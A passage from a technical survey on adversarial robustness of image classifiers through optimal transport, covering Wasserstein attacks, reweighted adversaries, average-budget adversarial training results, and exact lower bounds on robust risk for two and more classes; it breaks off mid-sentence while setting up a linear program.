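The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods need a surrogate such as cross-entropy. Le and colleagues prove that surrogates can rank classifiers in the wrong order. For example, suppose that in a problem with ten classes, one classifier always gives the true label a probability of 0.12 and every other label less than 0.10. This classifier is always right, but its cross-entropy is 2.12. A second classifier always gives the true label 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, so it has a lower cross-entropy of 0.71 despite always being wrong. If these probabilities don't change with the input, no attack affects the comparison, and a learner who minimises the worst-case cross-entropy will choose the second classifier.

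Le and colleagues also looked for the problem in trained networks. They compared eight CIFAR-10 networks with a reference network and point to one case where the network with higher accuracy under attack also had higher cross-entropy under attack. The extreme reversals in their experiments come from single images that they selected for the purpose. So the problem occurs in practice, but their comparison doesn't establish how often it affects training.

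Their own attack uses gradients only to look for nearby errors and then maximises the error rate directly. For each correctly classified image, it picks the highest-scoring wrong classes (three for CIFAR-10). For each of these, it follows the gradient of that class's score minus the true class's score, taking up to 16 steps, each a quarter of the budget. Once the network misclassifies the image, the search repeatedly halves the interval between the last correctly classified input and the first misclassified one, to avoid moving the image farther than necessary. It keeps the nearest error it has found.

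A linear program then sets how much of each image's mass to send to its candidate without exceeding the average budget. Earlier attacks moved each image as a whole to a single destination, and could use budget on images that never became misclassified and move others further than necessary.

The next table gives the accuracy of one ResNet-18 per data set. Each pixel can change by at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet.

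| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.59% | 65.45% | 52.92% |
| Radius, AutoAttack | 55.54% | 27.68% | 25.26% |
| W_2, attack of Bai and colleagues | 46.71% | 14.52% | 15.26% |
| W_2, same attack with optimised masses | 31.42% | 8.14% | 8.29% |
| W_2, full method of Le and colleagues | 25.19% | 4.09% | 2.65% |

In the fourth row, the older attack only supplies candidates, at both the normal budget and four times that budget, and the same halving then refines them. So much of the improvement comes from dividing the budget better. Le and colleagues' full method gave the lowest accuracy under W_2 on all 18 networks they tested. Against a fixed radius, where there is no budget to divide, it was weaker than AutoAttack on all three networks in the table.

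Accuracy measured under any attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a better search might find more errors. The new method's pseudocode has no step that keeps pixels between 0 and 1, so some candidates may not be valid images, and its results may look better than they should. Even so, a drop from 46.71% to 25.19% makes earlier claims about accuracy under average budgets hard to trust.

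### Moving the data and reweighting it

All the attackers so far keep the weight of each example. Birrell and Ebrahimi let the attacker change the weights as well, and Birrell and Shen explain the construction. The attacker first reweights the data distribution μ to get an intermediate distribution η, then moves the inputs of η to get ν. The total cost is

min over η of { D(η‖μ) + C(η, ν) }

where D is a divergence such as Kullback-Leibler and C is the transport cost. Reweighting alone can't create new inputs. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* makes a related point, that a set of distributions defined by a divergence seems to have no strong theoretical connection with standard adversarial training.

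If the total may not exceed r and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst-case risk is

inf over γ > 0 of { γr + γ log(average of e^(φ/γ)) }

Here φ is the same supremum as before, at price γ and with the chosen transport cost. The ordinary dual averages φ, whereas the exponential gives more weight to examples with a high φ, where the attack does most damage. Suppose three examples have φ values of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. The third receives 90% of the weight in training at a price of 1, and 40% at a price of 10 with the same φ values.

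This loosens the model's label rule. Each example keeps its label, but a class whose examples are easy to attack can gain weight while the others lose it, so the class proportions are no longer fixed. Mislabelled examples also tend to have a high loss and gain weight, which is a drawback if the training labels are unreliable.

Birrell and Shen report that, in the earlier experiments, the combination improved on standard adversarial training, TRADES and the softened cost of Bui and colleagues. Their own contribution, from 2026, is a set of statistical guarantees. For transport without reweighting and a loss between 0 and β, the optimal worst-case risk on n training examples exceeds the population optimum by more than 2D_n + t with probability at most e^(−2nt²/β²), where D_n measures the complexity of the set of networks. The same bound applies in the other direction. With 50,000 examples,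 β = 1 and t = 0.01, the bound is e^(−10), or about 0.005%.

The crucial quantity is D_n, which can be large for a large network and tends to zero as n grows only under further assumptions. The theorem also compares exact optima, whereas real training finds neither the exact worst attack nor the best weights. Still, the theorem covers softened costs, which earlier guarantees did not. For the version with reweighting, Birrell and Shen prove a similar bound for classification, with an extra term for each class to account for the chance that the sample under-represents that class.

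Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also combine the two kinds of distance, but they use the Wasserstein distance to represent the attacker and the Kullback-Leibler divergence to represent sampling error. They want to reduce robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps improving on the training data while getting worse on new data, and they report a significant reduction in their experiments.

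### Does training for an average budget help against a bounded radius?

In principle, training against a transport adversary could also protect against a radius attacker, because any guarantee for an average budget also covers a radius of the same size. The most direct test is in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, by Bai, He and colleagues (2025), a follow-up to the 2023 work. They replace the radius attacker in TRADES with a W_2 attacker that chooses its moves using ReDLR, but still train the network on cross-entropy. Since the budget is shared across the whole data set, they estimate Υ from a random 10% of the training images and give each batch a budget in proportion to its gradients.

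They used this to fine-tune five networks that already resisted radius attacks, for at most 20 passes over 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues (2019) and Chen and Lee (2024) had trained their networks on CIFAR-10 alone, while Gowal and colleagues (2020), Cui and colleagues (2023) and Wang and colleagues (2023) had added real or synthetic images. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly before and after fine-tuning, with a limit of 8/255 in both attacks.

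| Network | No attack | Radius | W_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| Chen and Lee | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Gowal | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| Cui | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| Wang | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

After fine-tuning, all five networks were more accurate under the W_2 attack and less accurate on untouched images. Against the radius-bounded attack, two networks improved and three got worse, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that fine-tuning maintained the original robustness to such attacks. With a lower learning rate, however, the Cui network lost only 0.7 points against the radius-bounded attack and still gained 4.3 under W_2.

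The choice of attacker may not have caused the changes in the radius column. Bai and colleagues suggest that three networks declined because they had been trained on far larger data sets and were then fine-tuned on only the original images. The two that improved may have benefited from more adversarial training of any kind. Fine-tuning the same networks for equally long against a radius attacker would separate the effect of the attacker from these other effects, but Bai and colleagues compare each network only with its state before fine-tuning.

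The measurements are also too coarse for effects this small. Bai and colleagues used a 20-step gradient attack, under which the Gowal network scored 66.4% before fine-tuning. In their 2023 paper, the same network scored 62.8% under AutoAttack, and that 3.6-point difference is larger than any change in the radius column. The W_2 gains have a similar weakness, because testing used essentially the same attack as training. Nobody has yet reported whether those gains hold under the stronger attack of Le and colleagues.

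Training against a W_2 attacker may also bring little benefit, because the attacker moves a few images far and most only a short way. In the example with four gradients, three of the images moved by 4.6/255, so training would seldom expose the network to the full 8/255 on them. A radius attacker moves every image the full distance.

On this evidence, training for an average budget does not reliably protect against attacks of bounded radius, so a defender who faces such attacks should train against that radius. The case for average-budget training is stronger where the attacker can shift effort between inputs, or where it turns a fixed radius into a soft limit, as Bui and colleagues do. For defenders who face both kinds of attacker, Bai and colleagues propose including both in one training objective, but they did not test this because of the computing time it would need.

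## Two classes: the lowest achievable error

If a network misclassifies 40% of images under attack, either its training fell short or no classifier could do better on that data. To find out which, we can compare its error with the optimal robust risk, the lowest worst-case risk any classifier can reach against the same attacker. For two classes and an attacker limited to a radius ε, optimal transport gives this risk exactly.

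### The theorem

Suppose both classes are equally common. Let P_1 and P_2 be the distributions of their inputs, each scaled to a total mass of 1, so that μ_1 = P_1/2 and μ_2 = P_2/2. Take one input from each class, and say that the pair can meet if the attacker is able to move both inputs to the same place. Now transport P_1 onto P_2 at a cost of 0 for each pair that can meet and 1 for each pair that can't, and let T_ε be the lowest total cost. T_ε is then the smallest share of the mass that any pairing leaves in pairs that can't meet. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that the optimal robust risk is

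R*_ε = ½(1 − T_ε)

Pydi and Jog found a shorter proof. If no pair can meet, T_ε is 1 and the risk is 0. If the classes can be paired so that every pair can meet, T_ε is 0 and no classifier does better than random guessing. At ε = 0 only identical inputs can meet, so the formula gives the lowest error without an attacker.

T_ε compares the two classes with each other and never exceeds 1, whereas the attacker's own transport cost applies to moves within a class. The coupling that transports P_1 onto P_2 only pairs inputs from the two classes and doesn't turn any class 1 input into a class 2 input.

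In a normed space, an attacker can move two inputs to the same point exactly when they are at most 2ε apart, because each can move up to ε towards the midpoint. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) traces this to the midpoint property, which requires a point halfway between any two inputs. Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 have this property, since the average of two images is an image. An example without it is the whole numbers, where for ε = 1.5 the inputs 0 and 3 are exactly 2ε apart but can't reach the same point, because each can move by only 1.

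The factor of two is easy to overlook. In one of Pydi and Jog's examples, one class sits at 0, the other is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and ε is 3/4. They give the optimal risk as 3/8, but their own theorem gives 1/2, because no two inputs are more than 1 apart and 2ε is 1.5. Their figure is correct if the attacker can move only the class at 0, because the threshold is then ε. Some of Dohmatob's bounds also use ε as the threshold, so they are valid but weaker than necessary when the attacker can move both classes.

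### Why the formula holds

One half of the proof shows that every classifier has risk at least (1 − T_ε)/2. Given any classifier f and any coupling of the two classes, the attacker can move both inputs of each pair that can meet to a common point, where the two losses add up to 1 whatever f outputs, as in the four-point example. Each class has weight 1/2, so the risk is at least half the share of the mass in pairs that can meet. The largest share any coupling achieves is 1 − T_ε, which gives the bound.

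For the other half, we need a classifier that does no worse than this. Pydi and Jog obtain one from Strassen's theorem, a form of transport duality for costs of 0 and 1:

T_ε = sup over closed sets S of { P_1(S) − P_2(S^2ε) }

Here S^2ε is the set of inputs within 2ε of S. Given such a set S, let the classifier answer 1 at every point within ε of S and 2 everywhere else. A class 1 input in S is safe, because the attacker can't move it out of the region where the answer is 1. A class 2 input is at risk only if it lies within ε of that region, and then it lies within 2ε of S. The worst-case risk is therefore at most

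½(1 − P_1(S) + P_2(S^2ε))

As S approaches the supremum, this bound approaches ½(1 − T_ε), so the two halves meet.

Bhagoji and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers, under mild conditions, attackers whose permitted changes don't come from a distance. They also show that some classifier attains the optimum exactly. Their proof starts with the pairs in the best coupling whose members can't meet, and requires the classifier to get both members right. The classifier must then give up any input that could meet one of these, which lets it get that input's partner right, and so on along a chain. If a chain required the classifier to keep and give up the same input, re-pairing the inputs along the chain would produce a coupling with a lower transport cost than the best one, which is impossible.

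Many earlier results on vulnerability relied on the errors a classifier makes without an attacker, so they gave no information about a classifier that makes none. The transport bound can be positive even when the unaltered data can be classified perfectly.

The first half of the proof also gives the attacker a single attacked distribution that works against every classifier. Dohmatob shows that this distribution makes the two classes overlap as much as the attacker can, and concludes that practitioners should train normally on such data instead of training adversarially. The advice doesn't follow, because a classifier that does well on this distribution can still do badly on another one the attacker could produce. Take the four points on a line (class A at 0 and 3, class B at 1 and 10, each with weight 1/4). At ε = 0.5, the attacker moves the points at 0 and 1 to 0.5. A classifier that answers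 A at the single point 3 and B everywhere else has a risk of 1/4 on this distribution, the lowest possible. But the attacker can then move the point at 3 to 3.1, which raises the risk to 1/2.

### Solving finite data by matching

When the data are finitely many points of equal weight, the transport problem becomes a matching problem. Suppose a line joins each class A point to every class B point it can meet. A matching is a set of these lines in which no two share a point, and each line in it forces one error. If the largest matching has M lines and there are N points in total, the optimal robust risk is M/N.

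The classifier comes from the König–Egerváry theorem, which Bhagoji and colleagues describe as essentially equivalent to their own theorem on finite data. By this theorem, the number of lines in the largest matching equals the smallest number of points needed to touch every line. The classifier accepts errors on these points. No two remaining points from different classes can meet, so the classifier can get all of them right whatever the attacker does.

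| ε | Pairs that can meet (A and B) | Largest matching | Optimal robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, 3 and 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3.5 | 0 and 1, 3 and 1, 3 and 10 | 2 | 1/2 |

Doubling the radius from 0.5 to 1 doesn't help the attacker, because both pairs use the point at 1, which can be matched only once. The best classifier at ε = 1 answers A below 6 and B above, and misclassifies that point. The risk stays at 1/4 until ε reaches 3.5. The attacker can then match all four points, and always answering A is as good as any other classifier.

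At ε = 3.5, matching the points in the wrong order gives the wrong answer. If we first match 3 with 1, the point at 0 has no partner left, since 10 is too far away, and we end up with only one pair. An algorithm must be able to undo earlier choices, here to match 0 with 1 and 3 with 10. Dohmatob's pseudocode specifies a "maximal" matching, which in graph theory means any matching that can't be extended, but the calculation needs the largest one.

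Dohmatob gives a running time proportional to k × min(n_1, n_2) × √max(n_1, n_2), where n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of points in the two classes and k measures how densely the lines connect the points. Bhagoji and colleagues instead compute all distances between the classes, replace each with 0 if it is at most 2ε and 1 otherwise, and pass the table to a standard assignment solver. They use this method to get lower bounds for image data.

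Cheaper bounds are available from the ordinary Wasserstein distances between the two classes. Pydi and Jog prove that T_ε is 0 exactly when W_∞(P_1, P_2) ≤ 2ε. In the four-point example this distance is 7, which again gives a risk of 1/2 at ε = 3.5. For finite p they prove

R*_ε ≥ ½(1 − (W_p(P_1, P_2)/2ε)^p)

but they warn that this bound is often too loose to use. At ε = 3.5 it gives 0.21 for p = 1 and stays below 0.25 for every p, half the true value.

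Another simple bound needs only the centre and spread of each class. Suppose the centres are 1 apart, 90% of each class lies within 2 of its centre, and ε is 2.5. Two inputs from the central parts of opposite classes are then at most 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 apart, which is 2ε, so the attacker can move both to the same point. Pairing the central parts puts at least 90% of the mass in such pairs, so every classifier has a worst-case risk of at least 0.45. Dohmatob's general bound for classes with light tails, adjusted to a threshold of 2ε, gives 0.40 here because it is based on the worst pairing rather than the best.

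### A price on movement, and unequal classes

Now replace the radius with a price of |x − x′|/2 per unit of mass moved. The lowest cost of bringing a pair together is

c_12(x_1, x_2) = inf over x′ of { c(x_1, x′) + c(x_2, x′) }

which here is |x_1 − x_2|/2. One unit of mass from each class, once brought together, forces a loss of 1 in total. The attacker therefore profits from a pair only if its meeting cost is below 1, and should leave other points alone. Kim and Kwon show that the value of the game is

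max over π of ∫ (1 − c_12(x_1, x_2)) dπ(x_1, x_2)

where π pairs mass from class 1 with mass from class 2 and may leave any amount of either unpaired. They identify this as optimal partial transport, a problem that Caffarelli and McCann introduced. Ordinary transport must move everything, whereas partial transport moves only what is worth moving.

In the four-point example, bringing 0 and 1 together costs 1/2 per unit of mass, which leaves a net gain of 1/2 per unit on a mass of 1/4. The pair 3 and 1 costs 1 per unit and has a net gain of zero, and the pairs that include 10 have a negative net gain. The value of the game is therefore 1/8.

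A classifier that attains this value must split its probability between the two classes at some points. Let f_A be 1 at x = 0, fall to 1/2 at x = 1, rise to 1 at x = 2, stay there until x = 5 and fall to 0 at x = 7. It never changes faster than 1/2 per unit of distance, so no move gains the attacker more than it costs. The only loss is 1/2 at the point at 1, which has weight 1/4. A classifier that must choose a single class at each point can do no better than 1/4, which it achieves by misclassifying the point at 1.

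Partial transport also handles classes of unequal weight, for which an ordinary coupling of μ_1 and μ_2 doesn't exist. When the attacker's budget is a radius ε, c_12 is 0 for pairs that can meet and infinite for the rest, so the optimal robust risk is the largest mass that can be matched in such pairs. It can't exceed the weight of the smaller class. For example, if the two A points have weight 0.4 each and the two B points 0.1 each, then at ε = 0.5 the attacker can pair only 0.1 of the mass at 0 with the 0.1 at 1, so the risk is 0.1. At ε = 3.5 the risk is 0.2, the whole of class B, and the best classifier always predicts A.

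In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog prove the formula for unequal classes by generalising Strassen's theorem to distributions of different mass. Another method, which Kim and Kwon attribute to Caffarelli and McCann, reduces the problem to ordinary transport by adding an isolated dummy point to balance the two masses. Any mass sent to the dummy point counts as unpaired.

### Normally distributed classes

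Normal distributions are among the few continuous distributions that allow an exact answer. In this example, both classes are equally common and normally distributed with variance 1, class 1 with mean 1 and class 2 with mean −1. Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If the classifier switches at 0, the attacker can make it misclassify every class 1 input below ε, which has probability Q(1 − ε). By symmetry, the probability is the same for class 2.

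The attacker can force this error on any classifier by moving all of class 1 down by ε and all of class 2 up by ε. This shifts the means to 1 − ε and −(1 − ε), and the lowest possible error is then again Q(1 − ε). The optimal robust risk is therefore 0.159 without an attack, 0.309 at ε = 0.5 and 0.5 at ε = 1.

The best boundary stays at 0 until ε reaches 1. Pydi and Jog point out that beyond this, the same boundary is worse than ignoring the input and always giving the same answer. At ε = 1.5, the boundary has an error of 0.69 under attack, while the constant classifier has an error of 0.5.

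Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem for any number of features when the classes have means m and −m and the same covariance matrix Σ. The attacker again shifts each class towards the other by a fixed vector z, choosing z within the radius so that as little as possible of m remains. The optimal robust risk is Q(α), where

α = min over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of √((m − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − z))

and a linear classifier attains it. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1 and ε limits the largest change to any feature. The attacker then shrinks every entry of m by ε, or to 0 if the entry is smaller than that.

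With ε = 0.2, the attacker can reduce m = (1, 0.2) to (0.8, 0). The second feature was slightly informative, but the attacker can erase it, so the best classifier uses only the first. The lowest achievable error rises from Q(1.02) = 0.154 to Q(0.8) = 0.212.

### Accuracy with and without an attacker

The best classifier changes with ε, so no single classifier is best both with and without an attack. The difference in error is slight with one weak feature but large with 100 independent weak features of mean 0.2 alongside the strong one. The table gives the errors of the best classifier without an attack, which weights each feature by its mean, and the best classifier at ε = 0.2, which uses only the strong feature.

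| Weak features | Classifier | No attack | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All features | 0.154 | 0.216 |
| 1 | Strong feature only | 0.159 | 0.212 |
| 100 | All features | 0.013 | 0.360 |
| 100 | Strong feature only | 0.159 | 0.212 |

Together, the 100 weak features are more informative than the strong one, and ignoring them raises the error from 1% to 16% when there is no attack. But if a classifier uses them, an attacker can alter all 100 at once, and the small effects add up. Bhagoji and colleagues connect this with a finding from the same year by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary classifiers rely on useful but non-robust features.

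Both classifiers are built from the exact distributions, so more data or better training wouldn't remove the trade-off. The better choice depends on how often attacks occur. With 100 weak features, the robust classifier has the lower average error only if the attacker alters about half of all inputs or more.

In this family of examples, the trade-off comes from a mismatch between the shape of the attacker's permitted changes and the shape of the data. If ε limits Euclidean distance instead and Σ is the identity, the best attack shortens m without changing its direction, so the same classifier is best at every ε up to the length of m. For m = (1, 0.2) and ε = 0.2, its error under attack is 0.206.

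When the classes differ in spread, a trade-off can appear even with a single feature. Pydi and Jog work out the case of two normal distributions with the same mean. Suppose that mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2 for the wide class and 1 for the narrow one. The best classifier labels inputs "narrow" between −b and b and "wide" outside. Without an attacker, b is 1.36, where the two densities are equal. Under attack, wide-class inputs can be misclassified out to a distance of b + ε from 0, and narrow-class inputs from b − ε outward. The best b therefore makes the wide density at b + ε equal to the narrow density at b − ε, so b is 2.35 for ε = 0.5.

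| Boundary b | No attack | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 0.339 | 0.519 |
| 2.35 | 0.389 | 0.455 |

The old boundary runs through a region where the narrow class is still dense, so a small perturbation moves many of that class's inputs across it. Moving the boundary outwards protects them but puts more wide-class inputs on the wrong side.

### What the best classifiers look like

When the attacker can move each input only within a fixed radius, two-class problems always have an optimal classifier that commits to one class at each input, as Kim and Kwon note, citing earlier work. To see why, take any probabilistic classifier f. For each number t between 0 and 1, define a classifier that assigns class 1 where f_1 is above t and class 2 elsewhere. The worst-case risk of f is exactly the average of these classifiers' worst-case risks over all t, so at least one of them does as well as f. The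 argument doesn't extend to three or more classes. It also fails when the attacker is penalized for movement instead of limited to a radius. In that setting, assigning probability to both classes lowered the four-point value from 1/4 to 1/8.

For a classifier that assigns each input a single label, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk plus the mass of correctly classified inputs that the attacker can push across the boundary. For small ε and smooth data, this mass is roughly ε times the length of the boundary, with more weight where the data are dense. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray therefore treat adversarial training as ordinary classification with a penalty on long, winding boundaries.

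Making the regions more detailed than the attacker's reach also doesn't lower the error. A class 1 input is safe only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies in the region the classifier labels 1. If we keep only the parts of this region that such balls cover, Pydi and Jog's results on expanding and shrinking sets imply that every safe class 1 input stays safe and no class 2 input becomes newly vulnerable. We can therefore choose a best classifier whose class 1 region is a union of balls of radius ε. In the plane, keeping only these parts rounds off the corners of a square and deletes any strip narrower than 2ε.

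The best classifier need not be unique. In the four-point example with ε = 0.5, moving the boundary between 3 and 10 from 6 to 7 does not change the risk. The learner can also give up either the point at 0 or the point at 1, and the two resulting classifiers label some of the data points differently. Frank's *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* treats two optimal classifiers as equivalent if every classifier whose region lies between theirs is also optimal. By this definition, moving the boundary from 6 to 7 gives an equivalent classifier, but the two ways of giving up a point are not equivalent. For example, a classifier that answers A only between 0.4 and 0.6 and from 2 to 6 lies between them, yet the attacker can make it wrong at both 0 and 1.

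Kim and Kwon prove a stronger uniqueness result for smoother costs. They assume that the feature cost is strictly convex and grows faster than distance, as (d/ε)^p does for p > 1, and that each class has a density and a connected support. The best attack is then unique. If that attack leaves some mass unpaired, the best classifier is also unique, except on inputs with probability zero. If all the mass is paired, which requires equally common classes, the learner can shift loss from one class to the other without changing the total. They say uniqueness in partial transport was previously known only for squared distance. Their theorem doesn't cover the radius cost or the cost |x − x′|/2. Under the latter, the learner in the four-point example can put the whole loss of 1/2 on the point at 1 or divide it equally between the points at 0 and 1, and the value is 1/8 either way.

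## More than two classes: the lowest achievable error

With two classes, the attacker makes pairs of inputs from different classes identical, so the classifier must get one input in each pair wrong. The attacker can merge more than two inputs when there are more classes. For example, if it turns a 4, a 7 and a 9 into the same image, the classifier must get two of the three wrong. García Trillos and colleagues extend the two-class formula to such attacks by rewriting the game as a problem for the attacker alone.

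### A measure that covers every class

The total mass is 1, so the risk is 1 minus the mass that the classifier gets right:

R(f, ν) = 1 − Σ_i ∫ f_i(x) dν_i(x)

The attacker therefore tries to minimize the correctly classified mass plus the transport cost. The value of the game doesn't change if the attacker moves first, so we can fix an attack ν and let the learner reply. At each place, the learner does best by choosing the class with the most mass there. Suppose the attacker puts 0.30 of class A, 0.20 of class B and 0.05 of class C at one place. The learner chooses A, which gets 0.30 right and 0.25 wrong.

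Let λ be the measure that has, at each place, the largest of the class masses, which is 0.30 in this case. It is the smallest measure that covers every class, meaning that λ ≥ ν_i in every region for every i. Its total mass |λ| is exactly what the learner can get right, so the attacker has to solve

B* = min over λ, ν_1, …, ν_K of { |λ| + Σ_i C(μ_i, ν_i) }, with λ ≥ ν_i for every i

and the value of the game is 1 − B*. For an attacker limited to a radius, this is the optimal robust risk.

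With the four points on a line (class A at 0 and 3, class B at 1 and 10, each with weight 1/4) and a radius of 0.5, the attacker moves the points at 0 and 1 to 0.5. λ then has mass 1/4 at each of 0.5, 3 and 10, so |λ| = 3/4 and the risk is 1/4. If moving a unit of mass from x to x′ instead has a transport cost of |x − x′|/2, the same attack has a total cost of 1/8, so B* is 7/8 and the value is 1/8. Both results agree with the two-class theory.

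Because labels are fixed, each ν_i must keep the mass of μ_i, so the covering measure has at least the mass of the largest class. If the adversary could relabel points freely, a covering mass of 1/K would be enough, and the risk would again be 1 − 1/K.

García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalised barycenter problem. The classical Wasserstein barycenter of several probability distributions is a kind of average, the distribution to which they can all be moved at the lowest total transport cost. In the generalised problem, the classes may differ in mass, each needs to fill only part of λ, and the mass of λ is added to the total cost.

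### Groups with at most one point per class

We can turn this into a transport problem by cutting λ into layers. In the example with masses 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, the bottom layer contains 0.05 of each class, the next contains 0.15 each of A and B, and the top contains 0.10 of A alone. The layer heights of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10 add up to the 0.30 of λ. The classes in a layer have equal mass there, so we can divide that mass into groups with one input from each of its classes.

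Let G be a set of classes. Bringing together one input x_i from each class in G costs

c_G = inf over x′ of Σ_{i in G} c(x_i, x′)

per unit of mass. Let π_G be the joint distribution that records how much mass each such group receives. The attacker's problem becomes

B* = min Σ_G ∫ (1 + c_G) dπ_G

where the groups together must use up exactly the mass μ_i of each class i. The 1 is the covering mass that a group needs, however many classes it contains. An input that the attacker leaves alone is a group of one, with c_G = 0.

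An ordinary coupling has two marginals, the distributions at its two ends. Here π_G has one marginal for every class in G, so problems of this kind are known as multimarginal optimal transport. A group of k inputs contains k units of mass for every unit of λ, and the learner gets at most one of them right. The value of the game is therefore also

1 − B* = max Σ_G ∫ (|G| − 1 − c_G) dπ_G

where |G| is the number of classes in G. With two classes, this is the partial transport formula.

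No group needs two inputs of the same class, because the same answer is correct for both. The largest possible groups are not always best for the attacker. Suppose the attacker can move points a, b and c, which belong to three different classes, to a common location. Suppose it can also merge each of them with one further point of another class that is out of reach of the rest. If the six points each have weight 1/6, merging a, b and c forces a risk of 2/6, while merging each of them with its own neighbour forces 3/6.

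Three classes allow 7 sets G and ten classes allow 1,023, each with its own π_G. García Trillos and colleagues also combine the π_G into one coupling with K identical marginals. Half of each marginal is the data distribution and the other half is a dummy point, which fills the empty places when a group has fewer than K members. The cost of a group is then the value of B* for a data set containing only its members, each with weight 1/K. The attacker can therefore first solve all the games on K or fewer points and then decide how to group the data. It also follows that some optimal attack moves mass only to the lowest-cost meeting points of K or fewer data points, so there are finitely many destinations to consider when the data are finite.

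### Three classes at the corners of a triangle

García Trillos and colleagues work out the case of three classes with one point each. Suppose the points are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, each with weight 1/3, and the attacker can move each point a Euclidean distance of up to ε. Two corners can meet at the midpoint between them once ε reaches 1. All three can meet once ε reaches 2/√3 ≈ 1.155, the distance from each corner to the centre.

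Suppose ε is between these values. If the attacker merges one pair and leaves the third point alone, the risk is 1/3, the same value the two-class theory gives for one pair of classes at a time. The attacker does better by splitting the mass at every point, sending 1/6 to each of the two nearest midpoints. Each midpoint then has equal amounts of two classes. The covering measure λ has mass 1/6 at each of the three midpoints, so |λ| = 1/2 and the risk is 1/2.

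The learner can keep the risk to at most 1/2. Any two of the discs of radius ε around the corners overlap, but no place lies in all three. Where two discs overlap, the classifier gives each of their classes probability 1/2, and elsewhere in the discs it gives the only possible class probability 1. Wherever the attacker moves a point, the classifier therefore gives its true class a probability of at least 1/2.

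A deterministic classifier, which outputs one class for each input, can't match this. To protect a class, it must output that class throughout the class's disc. Since any two discs overlap, it can protect only one class, and the attacker can make it wrong on the other two. Its risk is therefore at least 2/3, and a classifier that always outputs the same class attains this bound.

| Radius ε | Largest group | Optimal robust risk | Best deterministic classifier |
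|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.155 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1.155 or more | 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With a budget of 1.155, the attacker can move everything to the centre. A covering mass of 1/3 is then enough, and randomising no longer helps the learner.

The risk depends on the class proportions as well as the geometry. Suppose ε is still between 1 and 1.155 but the weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The attacker can match all the mass by putting 0.25 each of the first and second classes at the midpoint between their corners, 0.15 each of the first and third at theirs, and 0.10 each of the second and third at theirs. The risk is again 1/2, while the best deterministic classifier has a risk of 0.60. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first class outweighs the other two together. The best attack then matches both of them with the first class, for a risk of 0.4, and always predicting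 the first class is optimal. If the attacker instead put 0.05 each of the second and third classes at their midpoint, less of the first class would be matched and the risk would drop to 0.35.

### Why the learner may need to randomise

With two classes and a bounded radius, a suitable threshold turns the best probabilistic classifier into an equally good deterministic one. With three classes, thresholding can fail. In the triangle example, the best probabilistic classifier gives two classes probability 1/2 each where their discs overlap. Any threshold below 1/2 assigns the overlap to both classes, and any higher threshold assigns it to neither.

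The order of moves explains the difference between 1/2 and 2/3. If the attacker moved first, a deterministic learner could see the masses at the midpoints and achieve a risk of 1/2. When the learner moves first, a deterministic classifier reveals where every boundary lies, and the attacker can use this to raise the risk to 2/3. García Trillos and colleagues prove that when only pairs can meet and no class outweighs the other two, no deterministic classifier can be part of an equilibrium.

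Randomising removes this disadvantage only while the attacker doesn't know the outcome of the random choice. A learner can reproduce the probabilities of any probabilistic classifier by drawing one deterministic classifier at random and using it for every input. If the attacker found out which classifier was drawn, it could force a risk of at least 2/3 in the triangle after every draw.

Networks in use normally answer with the top-scoring class, so they are deterministic in this sense. The optimal robust risk is still a lower bound on their error, but they may be unable to reach it, and with more classes the gap can be large. Suppose ten equally common classes sit at the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of the triangle, again with sides of length 2. For ε between 1 and 1.155, every two points can meet but no three can. The optimal robust risk is then 1/2, while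 a deterministic classifier can protect only one class and has a risk of at least 0.9. As ε grows, larger groups can meet, and the optimal risk rises to 0.9 at ε ≈ 1.342, where all ten can. Real data are unlikely to be this symmetrical, but the example shows that an error well above the lower bound doesn't prove that training was at fault.

The triangle can't occur if the radius limits the largest change to any pixel. The set of permitted images around each point is then a box with sides parallel to the axes, and if every two boxes in a group overlap, they all share a point. Randomising can still help. Suppose there are five equally weighted points in the plane, with class A at (0, 0) and (3, 2), class B at (2, 0) and (1, 3), and class C at (−1, 1). If each coordinate may change by at most 1, every point can meet exactly two others, and the possible pairs form a ring. The attacker splits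 each point between its two neighbours, which gives a risk of 1/2. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five points, so its risk is at least 3/5.

### A linear program over feasible groups

For finite data and a radius, the attacker's problem is a linear program. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, set it up as follows. A feasible group is a set of data points with different labels that all lie within ε of some common place. Let m(z) be the weight of the data point z, and let w(g) ≥ 0 be the mass that the attacker assigns to the group g. The program is to

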